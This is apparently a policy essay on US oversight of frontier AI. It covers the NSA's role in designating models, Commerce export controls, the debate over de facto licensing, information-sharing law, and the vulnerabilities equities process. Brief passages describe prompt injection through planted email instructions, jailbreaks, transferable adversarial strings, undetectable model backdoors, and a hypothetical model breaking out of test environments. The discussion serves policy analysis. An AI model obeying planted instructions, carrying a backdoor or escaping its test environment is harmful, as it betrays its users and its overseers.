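Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation of technology, thinks the label is already a form of compulsion. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." This is true of a model on public sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. But the NSA will struggle to measure an unreleased model it doesn't have, so a developer who refuses access before release, when the label would matter most, can probably avoid a well-founded determination. Koopman is right, however, that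 a developer cannot contest the result.

The answer changes if Commerce treats designation as a reason for export controls. If the NSA Director designates a model and Commerce then sends its developer a letter like the one Anthropic received, the developer must keep the model from foreigners. Commerce has a statute it can cite, but it is doubtful that the statute applies if it covers only exports linked to weapons of mass destruction. Breaking export rules can bring heavy fines and, for deliberate violations, prison. Designation followed by such a letter would be regulation, and it would be unfair because the test is secret and the letter is confidential. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review.

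In that case the NSA could not fairly call itself just an adviser. Commerce would sign the letter, but the Director's finding would have started the process, and Commerce officials without access to the classified tests would struggle to question that finding.

Commerce imposed the June controls without a designation, on the basis of a report about one model's safeguards, and its letter met the first three parts of the test by itself. The controls therefore show that Commerce can regulate an AI model, but not that the NSA has begun to. No public document links a designation to an export control, and none seems to show that the Director has designated any model. But the tests and the letters are kept from the public, so outsiders might not learn of such a link if one existed.

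The White House's request to OpenAI fits neither description. It imposed no legal duty, so it was not regulation. But the government had shut down a competitor's newest models less than two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had good reason to consider what might happen if it refused. If officials meant to threaten the company, the request was coercion.

### The argument over de facto licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the distinctions between these bodies matter little. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the administration now sets the standard for powerful models, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public may have them. "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one," he writes. On this view it doesn't matter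 that the NSA's part is voluntary, because every developer has seen what Commerce did to Anthropic.

Officials' language supports his argument. Lutnick spoke of having "approved" Fable 5, and Anthropic's release from the controls came with promises about future models and a warning that the controls could return. ARI, another policy group, reached the same conclusion in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which calls the June actions "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

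Conner worries most about favouritism. He says the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the President's family had invested. He does not claim that either has happened. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. But he objects to a president doing so alone and in secret, and wants Congress to set the rules.

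The administration says it has no licensing system and does not want one. The order's opening section promises to avoid "overly burdensome regulation", and section 3 disclaims any requirement for approval. Cairncross told a security conference in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" going through the necessary process. He wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which companies and the government exchange information and respond quickly to problems. Sacks defended the order on similar grounds, arguing that a voluntary review that delays nothing is hardly a licence.

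Cairncross has a point about speed, since an agency that took a year to write a rule about GPT-5.5 would have finished long after companies had replaced it. But the critics object to that flexibility. His office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 when there was no published standard that OpenAI could have met in advance. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) had already called this approach a "shadow AI policy", made through individual interventions without clear rules.

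"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to Fable 5 between 12 and 30 June, when Anthropic needed the government's permission to offer the model to foreigners. It fits the whole system less well. The two well-documented interventions both began in June, before the framework existed, and one was a request. A licensing system would also be unlikely to exempt any developer willing to publish its weights. The framework might replace these improvised interventions with a predictable process or make them routine, and outsiders cannot judge which is happening without reading it.

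The voluntary part could also become compulsory without another letter from Commerce. The newsletter writer hightechir argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the incentives would be enough. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer must take part to find out whether its model qualifies, and participants help choose who gets early access. Hightechir also says that companies might instead lose interest, making the framework irrelevant, because nothing forces them to use it.

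The companies mostly do not object to government review itself. On the day it received the letter, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI wanted "a repeatable process". Congress has begun to consider legislation. In July, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) released a bill with a section on "enabling" the testing of frontier models before public release, wording that suggests the bill would permit testing more than require it.

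Whether the system is voluntary in practice will be tested when a leading developer refuses to give the government access and releases a model that the NSA considers covered. The result will depend on whether Commerce responds with a letter. No developer is publicly known to have tried this.

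## Expertise, classified information and company cooperation

Developers would have less reason to refuse the NSA if they wanted its help, and supporters of the agency think they should. They argue that foreign intelligence services are trying to steal from AI companies, and that an agency that spies on those services will see their operations before the companies do. They also argue that some tests of a model depend on secrets that civilian testers aren't allowed to read, and that the NSA already has skilled staff and buildings where they can work on such secrets. They conclude that the NSA should do the work. Most of these claims are at least partly true, but the conclusion also assumes that whoever has the knowledge must do the job.

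### Who is spying on AI companies, and who notices

On 8 December 2026, the NSA warned in a statement that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency said it was helping the companies defend themselves so that they could develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". The passages Lotz quotes do not name any country, company or incident.

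According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters report, the NSA's statement also appeared to be a defence against stories that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research, so it is weak evidence of spying. The September advisory on distillation is stronger evidence because it names six Chinese companies and describes their methods. Nextgov/FCW reported in December that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs. Neither case involves a foreign state stealing a leading model's weights, but together they make it hard to doubt that AI companies are targets.

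Whether the NSA or the company notices an attack first depends on the method. If foreign officers discuss a planned break-in over a channel the NSA has tapped, the agency may know weeks before the victim. This is presumably what the NSA means by its "extensive threat insights". The developer may be better placed to notice a distillation campaign, because the questions arrive at its own servers, or an impostor's job application, which goes to its recruiters. Inside the United States, catching human spies is mainly the FBI's job.

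The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in August 2026 that it had "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in communication with leading AI firms about counterintelligence (protection against foreign spies). The committee did not say who had told it this. The finding supports the case for more government help, but it is awkward for the NSA, whose centre had by then existed for nearly three years.

To close the gap, the committee turned to the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates the government's work against foreign spies, rather than to the NSA. It directed them to write a joint strategy for briefing AI companies and researchers, including "bidirectional" exchanges in which companies also report what they have seen. The strategy is to cover academic and non-profit researchers, whereas the NSA pilot scheme in the committee's bill would reach only suppliers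 to the military and the intelligence agencies. Directions in a committee report are not law, though agencies usually follow them.

Engineers can't act on classified warnings they aren't cleared to read. The committee wants faster security clearances for AI companies, or "one-time read-ins", in which officials show someone a particular secret without granting lasting access. It is also wary of shortcuts, and in the same report it demands yearly figures on people who got access to intelligence outside the normal vetting process.

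Section 701 of the bill before the U.S. Congress would have the NSA rewrite its intelligence so that fewer readers need a clearance. One suggested technique is the "tear line", which separates the secret part of a document from a summary that officials can pass on. A developer's security team can often do without the secret part, because it needs to know which addresses to block but not how the NSA found them.

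### Tests that depend on secrets

The need for classified knowledge is clearest with nuclear weapons. A tester who asks a model about bomb design has to know which parts of the answer are correct, and the correct details are secret. Even a clever physicist without a clearance might be impressed by an answer that would never work. But the people who can judge such answers work mainly for the Energy Department and its laboratories, so this example does little to support a role for the NSA.

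Hacking tests require classified information less often. In the British institute's Zero Energy test, the testers needed no intelligence about foreign hackers to see whether a model had taken over the research systems. Classified information would help with narrower questions, such as whether a foreign intelligence service's tools can already do what the model did.

The NSA's best claim to expertise is in cryptography. It knows which codes protect government secrets and probably knows better than any outsider how close a mathematical advance comes to breaking them. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the agency the only one in the federal government with the skill and staff to test leading models by attacking them and to handle an encryption crisis.

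He is more convincing about encryption than about testing. Civilian testers at CAISI and its British counterpart have already examined leading companies' unreleased models. CAISI is short of staff, but Congress could fix that with money, whereas building a second NSA would take decades. As for secure facilities, CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing. Intelligence agencies are also vulnerable to intruders. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that hackers had got into an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

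Some members of Congress want a civilian body to do much of the same work as the NSA's centre. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) lists the attacks such a body should help defend against, including tampering with models, hidden instructions, extraction of a model through its answers and attacks through suppliers. Another text from the committee would put a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST, giving the civilian side a basis in statute, which CAISI has never had.

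### Lending expertise

The most common objection to putting the NSA in charge, made by Uren, is that hacking is only one of the dangers and the agency has no special knowledge of biology or chemistry. Social effects, such as whether chatbots mislead voters, are even further from its work, and many people would ask why a spy agency was studying their political opinions.

This objection doesn't rule out having the NSA handle the hacking part. The critics' better argument on that point is that an agency can lend its experts to another body. The government has been doing this since November 2024, when it created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The body now called CAISI chaired it from the start. The initial members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National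 Institutes of Health. NSA specialists can help design a hacking test, and biologists can help design a test on viruses, while a civilian body keeps the agreement with the developer.

When experts are on loan, the lender can recall them when it gets busy, and it may not send its best people in the first place. Civilian officials who cannot read the classified evidence also have to take the experts' word for it. Clearances would fix this, but only a firm order or a separate budget solves the staffing problem. Very little about the taskforce's results is public, so it is hard to say how well the arrangement has worked.

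The Energy Department's work with Anthropic is easier to assess. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024. The two then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. It should allow a student's question about reactor physics but not a request for help with a weapon. The government experts wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to see, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier. Anthropic announced the result in August 2025 and reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

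Anthropic never needed the secret designs, and the department had no say over when Claude was released. Still, nuclear weapons may be an unusually easy case for this kind of cooperation, because experts can summarize much of what they know in a list of signs. Such a list is harder to write for hacking, where the same request may come from a criminal or from a company checking its own network.

The Senate committee's bill contains two more ways to lend staff. It would give the intelligence agencies a counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. It would also create a fellowship for intelligence staff to work at technology companies and bring the experience back.

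Executive Order 14409 reverses this arrangement: civilians advise, and the NSA's Director makes the determination about each covered frontier model. This has advantages, because the Director can read all the evidence and one official can decide faster than a taskforce when a release is weeks away. The Director is a sensible person to apply the label as long as it means only "good at hacking", but that would change if officials or customers began to treat it as a judgement on whether a model is dangerous in general.

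### What a company will tell an adviser

Suppose a developer discovers that a laptop with access to an unreleased model has been sending data to an unknown server for a month. The engineers want help immediately, but the lawyers want to know who will read the report. The company has good reason to tell everything to an agency that can only give advice, but if the agency can also impose a fine, the lawyers will go through every sentence first. The details most useful to an investigator may be the most embarrassing, for example that six people shared one password and the company had ignored an earlier warning about it.

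A company may withhold information even from an adviser, because its customers could sue, the report could leak, or the adviser could have its own interests in a reported flaw. Compulsory reporting also reaches companies that would never volunteer anything, so governments have reason to want both voluntary and compulsory reports. It is difficult to keep what a company tells the adviser from reaching the enforcer. The usual answer is a use limitation, a legal rule that information shared for security purposes may not be used to enforce regulations against the company that shared it.

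### Australia's limited-use rule

Australia adopted such a rule for ASD, its signals intelligence agency, in November 2024. According to a parliamentary committee's report on the *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Bill 2024*, the government argued that companies were engaging less with ASD, which made it harder for the agency to follow threats and give timely advice. The government was promoting its own bill, but it had little obvious reason to invent a problem that reflected badly on its relations with industry.

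The rule in the Parliament of Australia's *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Act 2024* (2024) covers information about a past, current or potential cyber incident if the affected company gave it to ASD voluntarily or agreed to let ASD collect it. The definition of an incident includes the discovery of an unexpected weakness, so a company can be protected before anyone breaks in.

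ASD may pass the information on only for listed purposes, such as helping the company, warning others, advising ministers or assisting other intelligence agencies. It may give the information to an enforcement body, but neither ASD nor any recipient may use it to investigate or penalise the supplying company for a breach of the law, unless the breach is a criminal offence. Courts generally may not admit the information as evidence against that company, even in a criminal trial. The police could therefore use a report as a lead, but a conviction would need other evidence. ASD's staff cannot be forced to testify about the information, except at a coroner's inquest.

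This protection covers only the company that comes forward. If a developer reports that thieves got in through its cloud supplier, the Act does not stop a regulator from using the report against the supplier. The protection also excludes anything the company already had to report under certain laws, such as those on critical infrastructure.

The rule gives no immunity. The minister told parliament that it was "not a safe harbour", and an official consultation paper quoted in iTnews' *OAIC braces for impact of cyber info sharing* makes the same point. The Australian Signals Directorate (2024) explains that a regulator can still use its own powers to demand the facts from the company, and also states that "ASD is not a regulator". A separate Act gives similar protection to information shared with the National Cyber Security Coordinator (2026), the official who leads the government's response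 to major incidents.

A drawback is that regulators may learn of failures later, or not at all, because they cannot demand documents about a break-in they have never heard of. There seem to be no public figures on whether companies now tell ASD more. The Act is only two years old, and any rise in reports could be due to more attacks.

### The American law that keeps expiring

The closest American equivalent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits for sharing "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's internet address, a malicious file or an exploitable flaw, and exempts that information from public disclosure. Federal, state and local authorities may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement, but they may draw on it when writing cyber security rules.

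Congress designed the system with spy agencies in mind, making the Department of Homeland Security the main channel for electronic reports. It let the President add another agency, but not the Defense Department, and specifically not the NSA. The NSA still sees the reports because Homeland Security passes them on to other agencies. But protection from lawsuits generally depends on using the official channel, so a developer that emails the NSA directly may not get it.

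The Act may lapse this month. A stopgap law in September moved its expiry to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). On 8 December the House introduced another temporary spending bill that would extend the Act again and fund the government until 19 March. Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) reports that the Act has already lapsed a handful of times in two years. The Trump administration wants a renewal lasting several years, but the main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

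A coalition of 35 industry groups asked Congress in November to extend the protections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected if it lapses. But the risk of a lapse discourages new reports, because a careful lawyer will hesitate to approve one when the law may expire that week. The Senate Intelligence Committee's plan for AI companies faces the same risk, because it encourages the FBI and its partner to build on existing channels that give companies legal protection, and the Act provides the main one.

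### Candour once the adviser designates models

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google recently told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, according to VandeHei. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

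The Straits Times reports that the agency was considering going further, with possible rules that would require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, limit what commercial users could do to find weaknesses in codes, and give the NSA a "first look" at important code-breaking results. In its statement, the NSA denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology", but did not deny asking for a pause.

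VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models or any legal power that officials used, so the claim is hard to check. But he approves of how the government handled the matter, so the claim is not a critic's exaggeration.

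The disclosures did some good. They prompted the NSA to warn the public about encryption sooner than even the companies had expected, and to publish specific advice. The companies also kept talking, and on 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The White House publicised the statement. But these are large companies that need the government's goodwill for many other reasons. A smaller developer might decide to finish its research before telling the NSA.

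Designation creates the same temptation. A developer might ask the AI Security Center for help because its new model has started breaking out of test environments. The centre's staff would learn how well the model can hack, and they work for the Director who decides whether it is a covered frontier model. If the Director designated the model and Commerce later treated that as a reason for export controls, the developer would lose its foreign customers because it had asked for help. Executive Order 14409 promises limits on use for models handed over for the formal access period, but no public document extends those limits to what a company tells the centre at other times.

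Copying Australia's rule would not solve this. The rule bars officials from using information to pursue a breach of the law, and designation does not involve accusing anyone of a breach. The rule also covers incidents and weaknesses in computer systems, so it might not apply to a report that a model is unusually good at attacking other people's systems. The American Act has a similar gap, because a model's general skill at hacking is not a threat indicator.

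Congress could forbid the Director to base a model's designation on anything a company volunteers. But he might then have to ignore the best available evidence that a model can break into hospital computer systems, and that would be hard to defend after an attack. A narrower rule would protect what a company reveals about its own security failures but let him use what it reveals about a model's abilities. The developer with the suspicious laptop could then call the NSA the same night, though it might still hesitate to disclose the abilities of the model on the laptop.

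## An agency that both attacks and defends systems

Developers can report break-ins to the NSA, but the NSA also breaks into computers. Americans have argued since the 1980s about whether an agency that both attacks and defends systems should look after civilian security, and the same argument now applies to AI.

Suppose an NSA employee discovers that a specially written message makes a common office program run an attacker's code. American hospitals use the program, and so does a foreign ministry whose files the NSA would like to read. If the agency tells the program's maker, the maker can fix the flaw for both the hospitals and the ministry. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, it can get into the ministry's systems, but the hospitals remain open to anyone else who finds the flaw or steals it from the NSA.

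Keeping a flaw secret is less dangerous if nobody else can exploit it. Intelligence officials call such a flaw "nobody but us". Exploiting it might take, for example, a secret number or a huge amount of computing power. The judgement that nobody else can exploit a flaw can be wrong when it is made or become wrong later.

### Why Congress gave civilian standards to NIST

In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that gave the NSA's Director a leading role in protecting government computers, including some that held sensitive but unclassified information. Congress objected, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 made the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST the following year, responsible for security standards on civilian federal computers. The NSA kept responsibility for classified and military systems. The House committee behind the bill thought the NSA's habit of restricting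 information made it unsuitable for the civilian job.

The Act still told the civilian agency to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate. This was sensible, since the NSA employed far more cryptographers. But an adviser that knows much more than the agency it advises can end up making the decisions.

### A random number generator with a possible back door

Encryption depends on random numbers. An attacker who can predict the number a program uses to make a key can work out the key. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was much slower than the others.

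The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and uses two public constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on a mathematical curve. At each step it multiplies *Q* by *s* to get its output, and *P* by *s* to get its next secret number. This multiplication is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, so someone who sees the output, *sQ*, can't recover *s*.

But suppose that whoever chose the constants picked a private number, *d*, and made sure that *P* = *dQ*. That person can multiply the output by *d*:

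*d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*

The result gives the generator's next secret number, which lets anyone who knows *d* predict all of the generator's later output. Under the standard, the generator discards a small part of each output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. Nobody else can find *d* by studying *P* and *Q*, so the weakness is a nearly perfect case of "nobody but us".

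Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of choosing the constants this way. NIST kept the generator in the standard. In September 2013, the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using the generator and later removed it. Nobody has publicly produced *d*, so there is no proof that the NSA could predict the output. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's research director, called the agency's failure to drop its support for the generator after 2007 "regrettable".

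Attackers can take over a back door even if it requires a secret key. Juniper Networks, an American company, used the generator in its firewalls with its own value of *Q*. In 2015 Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its code, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one. Anyone who knew the matching *d* could have read customers' encrypted traffic.

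The 1987 Act had put NIST, a civilian agency, in charge of the standard, but NIST still approved the generator because it trusted the NSA's experts. Outside advisers who reviewed the affair in 2014 told NIST to build its own expertise so that it could reject the NSA's advice when necessary. Similarly, moving decisions about AI to a civilian body such as CAISI helps only if that body has people who can check what the NSA tells it.

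### The advice to split the agency, and the merger

After Snowden's leaks, President Obama appointed five people, including a former acting director of the CIA, to review American surveillance. Their report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (December 2013), recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Defense Department.

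The group gave several reasons. Hackers who find a way into a system may resist a repair that would lock them out. Defenders tend to lose arguments over money and attention, because a successful break-in produces intelligence that senior officials notice, while years of competent defence leave nothing to report. Many experts the group consulted also doubted that the NSA was committed to defending the country's important networks, most of which are run by private companies. The group accepted that attackers and defenders learn from each other, but thought they could keep doing so from separate agencies.

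The government did the opposite in 2016, when Admiral Michael Rogers, then the NSA's Director, merged the defensive directorate with the one for signals intelligence as part of a reorganisation called NSA21. He had complained that the agency had built "walls of granite" between the two.

The agency has since reversed some of this. In 2019 it created a Cybersecurity Directorate to give companies and other agencies more information about foreign threats (Matishak, 2026, *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit*). In July 2026 it brought back the name of its old hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, which NSA21 had folded into larger directorates. A former employee said the earlier reform "was not looked at as a useful thing" (Matishak, 2026, *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*). He objected that it had separated the people who build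 hacking tools from those who use them, so the name's return is not evidence about whether defenders should work beside attackers.

Tim Kosiba, the deputy director who led the revival, used to work in the hacking unit. In August he said that the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models. That isn't improper, but a developer could reasonably wonder whether the agency's offensive or defensive side wants the access.

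### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, and in May attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. Matishak writes that WannaCry hit 200,000 organisations in 150 countries. The American government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

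The National Audit Office found that WannaCry had disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts, and estimated that hospitals had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

The NSA's supporters can fairly point out that the patch was two months old when WannaCry spread, and that the victims hadn't installed it. Some victims would have ignored a patch from 2012 too, but five more years would have given many others time to install it or replace old machines. Against that, former officials told the Post that the tool had produced extraordinary intelligence. Outsiders can count the cancelled appointments but can't see the intelligence, so they can't judge whether keeping the flaw secret was worth it.

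The case shows that the danger of a secret flaw depends on how well its owner guards it. The NSA lost a working weapon even though it is supposed to be better at guarding secrets than almost anyone.

### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The government makes these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests that different agencies have in a decision. The process dates from 2010, and the fullest public account of it is a charter the White House published in November 2017.

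An agency that discovers a new flaw must submit it unless it is publicly known. Under the charter, a flaw counts as publicly known once the product's maker knows about it. The NSA runs the secretariat, which passes the submission to the other agencies within one working day. They normally have five working days to say whether they have an interest and whether they agree with the proposal to disclose or withhold the flaw. If the agencies can't settle a disagreement, it goes to a review board of ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security, the CIA and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The board can decide by majority vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

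The board considers how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. It also considers what intelligence the agencies could gather by exploiting the flaw and whether they could get it some other way. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the aim is to tell the maker within seven working days. The board reviews withheld flaws every year.

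Few figures have been published. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review in products made or used in the United States. The makers had already fixed some of the rest, and the NSA had kept the others secret. The government later reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including 10 that it had reviewed and kept secret in an earlier year, which is some evidence that the yearly review works.

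The public can't tell from either figure how much danger remains. The government didn't publish the number of flaws it kept in 2023, so the 39 it disclosed could be nearly all the flaws it knew about or a small part of them. In a percentage, a trivial bug in a little-used program also counts the same as EternalBlue. An agency could disclose 99 minor flaws, keep one that gives access to most of the world's office computers, and truthfully report a disclosure rate of 99%.

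The board doesn't review every flaw. The charter makes exceptions for certain agreements with partners and for sensitive operations, and the details are classified. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then explained that it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the method but not the technical details.

### Does the process cover weaknesses in AI models?

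It clearly does for ordinary bugs in the software around a model. If the NSA found that a popular program for running models let strangers download the weights, it would have to submit the flaw, just as it would submit a flaw in an email program.

Weaknesses in the model itself are harder to classify. The charter defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in an information system that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A sentence that makes an AI office assistant send its owner's files to a stranger fits this definition well. But the charter has exclusions, including the misuse of a device's available features to make it work in a non-standard way. A user who uses a story to get a chatbot to break its rules is arguably doing this, and so is someone who plants an instruction in an email, because the assistant is supposed to read emails.

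The definition of "new" is also a problem. Language models can mistake text in a document for a command, and this flaw is widely known. If the NSA found a wording that succeeds nine times in ten against one company's assistant, it could call this a new flaw or an example of the old one. An agency that wanted to keep the wording secret could use the second description to argue for leaving it out of the process.

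Section 710 of the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would have the NSA Director examine whether the process can handle flaws in AI. He has the experts to do this, but he also runs the hacking unit that would lose out if the examination led to a strict disclosure rule. A joint examination with CAISI and CISA would be easier to trust.

Repair also works differently for AI, which affects the choice of whether to disclose a flaw. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can add a filter or retrain the model and protect all its customers at once. Customers such as hospitals don't have to install anything, which was the step that failed with WannaCry. Disclosing a flaw in such a model therefore does more good than it would for most software. Disclosure does less good when the model's weights have been published, because nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded.

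The repair may also be incomplete. A programmer can often remove a software bug by changing a few lines, but a developer who trains a model to refuse one wording may find that a slightly different wording still works. An intelligence agency might then argue, with some justification, that disclosure gives up a useful method and protects nobody for long. But even a partial repair forces attackers to start again, and a developer can limit what the assistant is allowed to do in the meantime.

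The idea that "nobody but us" can use a weakness looks especially doubtful for AI. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to find strings of characters that made those models produce answers they were trained to refuse. The same strings often worked on other companies' commercial models, which the researchers could not inspect. An agency that saved such a method for use against a Chinese chatbot might well leave American chatbots open to it.

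Something closer to Dual_EC_DRBG is also possible in AI. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that works with a secret key. Anyone with the key can get the answer they want by slightly changing any input, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no practical amount of outside testing will reveal the backdoor. There is no public evidence that any agency has done this to a commercial model. The AI Security Center's advice to check hashes or require two people to unlock stored model weights could hardly hide a backdoor, because outsiders can see how these measures work. A dataset or security filter supplied by an intelligence agency would deserve more suspicion.

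### Flaws that reach the Treasury's clearinghouse

AI will also uncover many more ordinary software flaws, and someone will have to decide what to do about them. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteer. According to the White House text of the order, the clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning so that people don't get in each other's way, find and confirm flaws, and organise repairs. The Treasury had to consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director.

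The section deals only with repair. It doesn't mention the equities process, and it neither permits nor forbids withholding a flaw.

What happens to a flaw probably depends on who found it. If a bank's AI tool finds a bug in a database program and the bank tells the program's maker before telling the clearinghouse, the equities board has nothing left to decide, because the maker already knows. If government staff working at the clearinghouse find the bug, the 2017 charter seems to apply, and an intelligence agency could ask to keep it secret. A company might also report a flaw in someone else's product only to the clearinghouse, assuming that officials will pass it on. Section 2(d) points towards disclosure, but the company has no published guarantee of it.

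Delay is a problem even if everyone intends to repair the flaws. The order requires the clearinghouse to prioritise, so some confirmed flaws will wait for repair. If NSA staff see the list, they will know of flaws that can still be exploited. Nothing in section 2(d) stops them from using one in the meantime, or from arguing that a particular repair could wait longer.

The government could address most of this with a short written promise that every flaw a participant submits will go to the maker within a fixed number of days, and that no agency may use the flaw before then. The NSA would lose some intelligence, but the clearinghouse depends on voluntary participation. A software company that suspects the NSA is using its submissions to attack systems will find another way to report bugs.

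### What the NSA is known to have done with Mythos

The Financial Times reported in early June 2026 that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use the company's Mythos model for hacking, according to a summary in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026). Two people familiar with the arrangement thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and adapted the model.

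According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the NSA was reportedly one of the first 40 organisations with access to Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to people defending systems. The agency first used it on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's systems for weaknesses, and later explored using it for attacks.

Other articles repeated the story, including Ferreira (2026), *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. They don't independently confirm the offensive work, because they all rely on the Financial Times and its unnamed sources for it. DiMolfetta's separate report that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the June export controls supports the claim that the agency used the model, but doesn't show what for. So the NSA very probably used Mythos and probably prepared to use it for attacks,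 but no public evidence shows that it has attacked anyone with it. In public, the agency has described more routine uses of AI. Its cybersecurity chief said in September that AI would help analysts do work that now takes days or weeks "much faster", according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

The tests on Microsoft's systems raise the old question most directly, because hospitals and foreign ministries both run Microsoft software. None of these accounts explains what happened to any flaws the model found. The equities process should apply to such flaws, since its charter makes no exception for those found by a machine.

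But the process may not cope if AI finds many more flaws. Officials built it for flaws that skilled people found one at a time, and the government disclosed 39 in one year. According to Anthropic, Mythos can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If the NSA's copy found 39 serious flaws in a week, ten agencies could not debate each one carefully. They would have to adopt a general rule, and the choice of that rule would matter more than any decision about a single flaw.

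There is a good argument for making the rule favour disclosure. RAND, a research organisation, studied more than 200 secret flaws in 2017 and estimated that other people independently discovered fewer than 6% of such flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the rate at 15% to 20% in a study the same year. Both studies predate AI tools that can search for thousands of flaws. If the NSA uses a commercial model to find a flaw, a foreign service with a similar model may find it within months. A secret flaw should therefore now be less useful to the NSA and more dangerous to everyone else.

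### The request to pause cryptography research

The most recent dispute concerns mathematics that AI companies discovered themselves. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it. In a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed people said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused at the NSA's request. Google's work had more or less stopped in November, and one of the two said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

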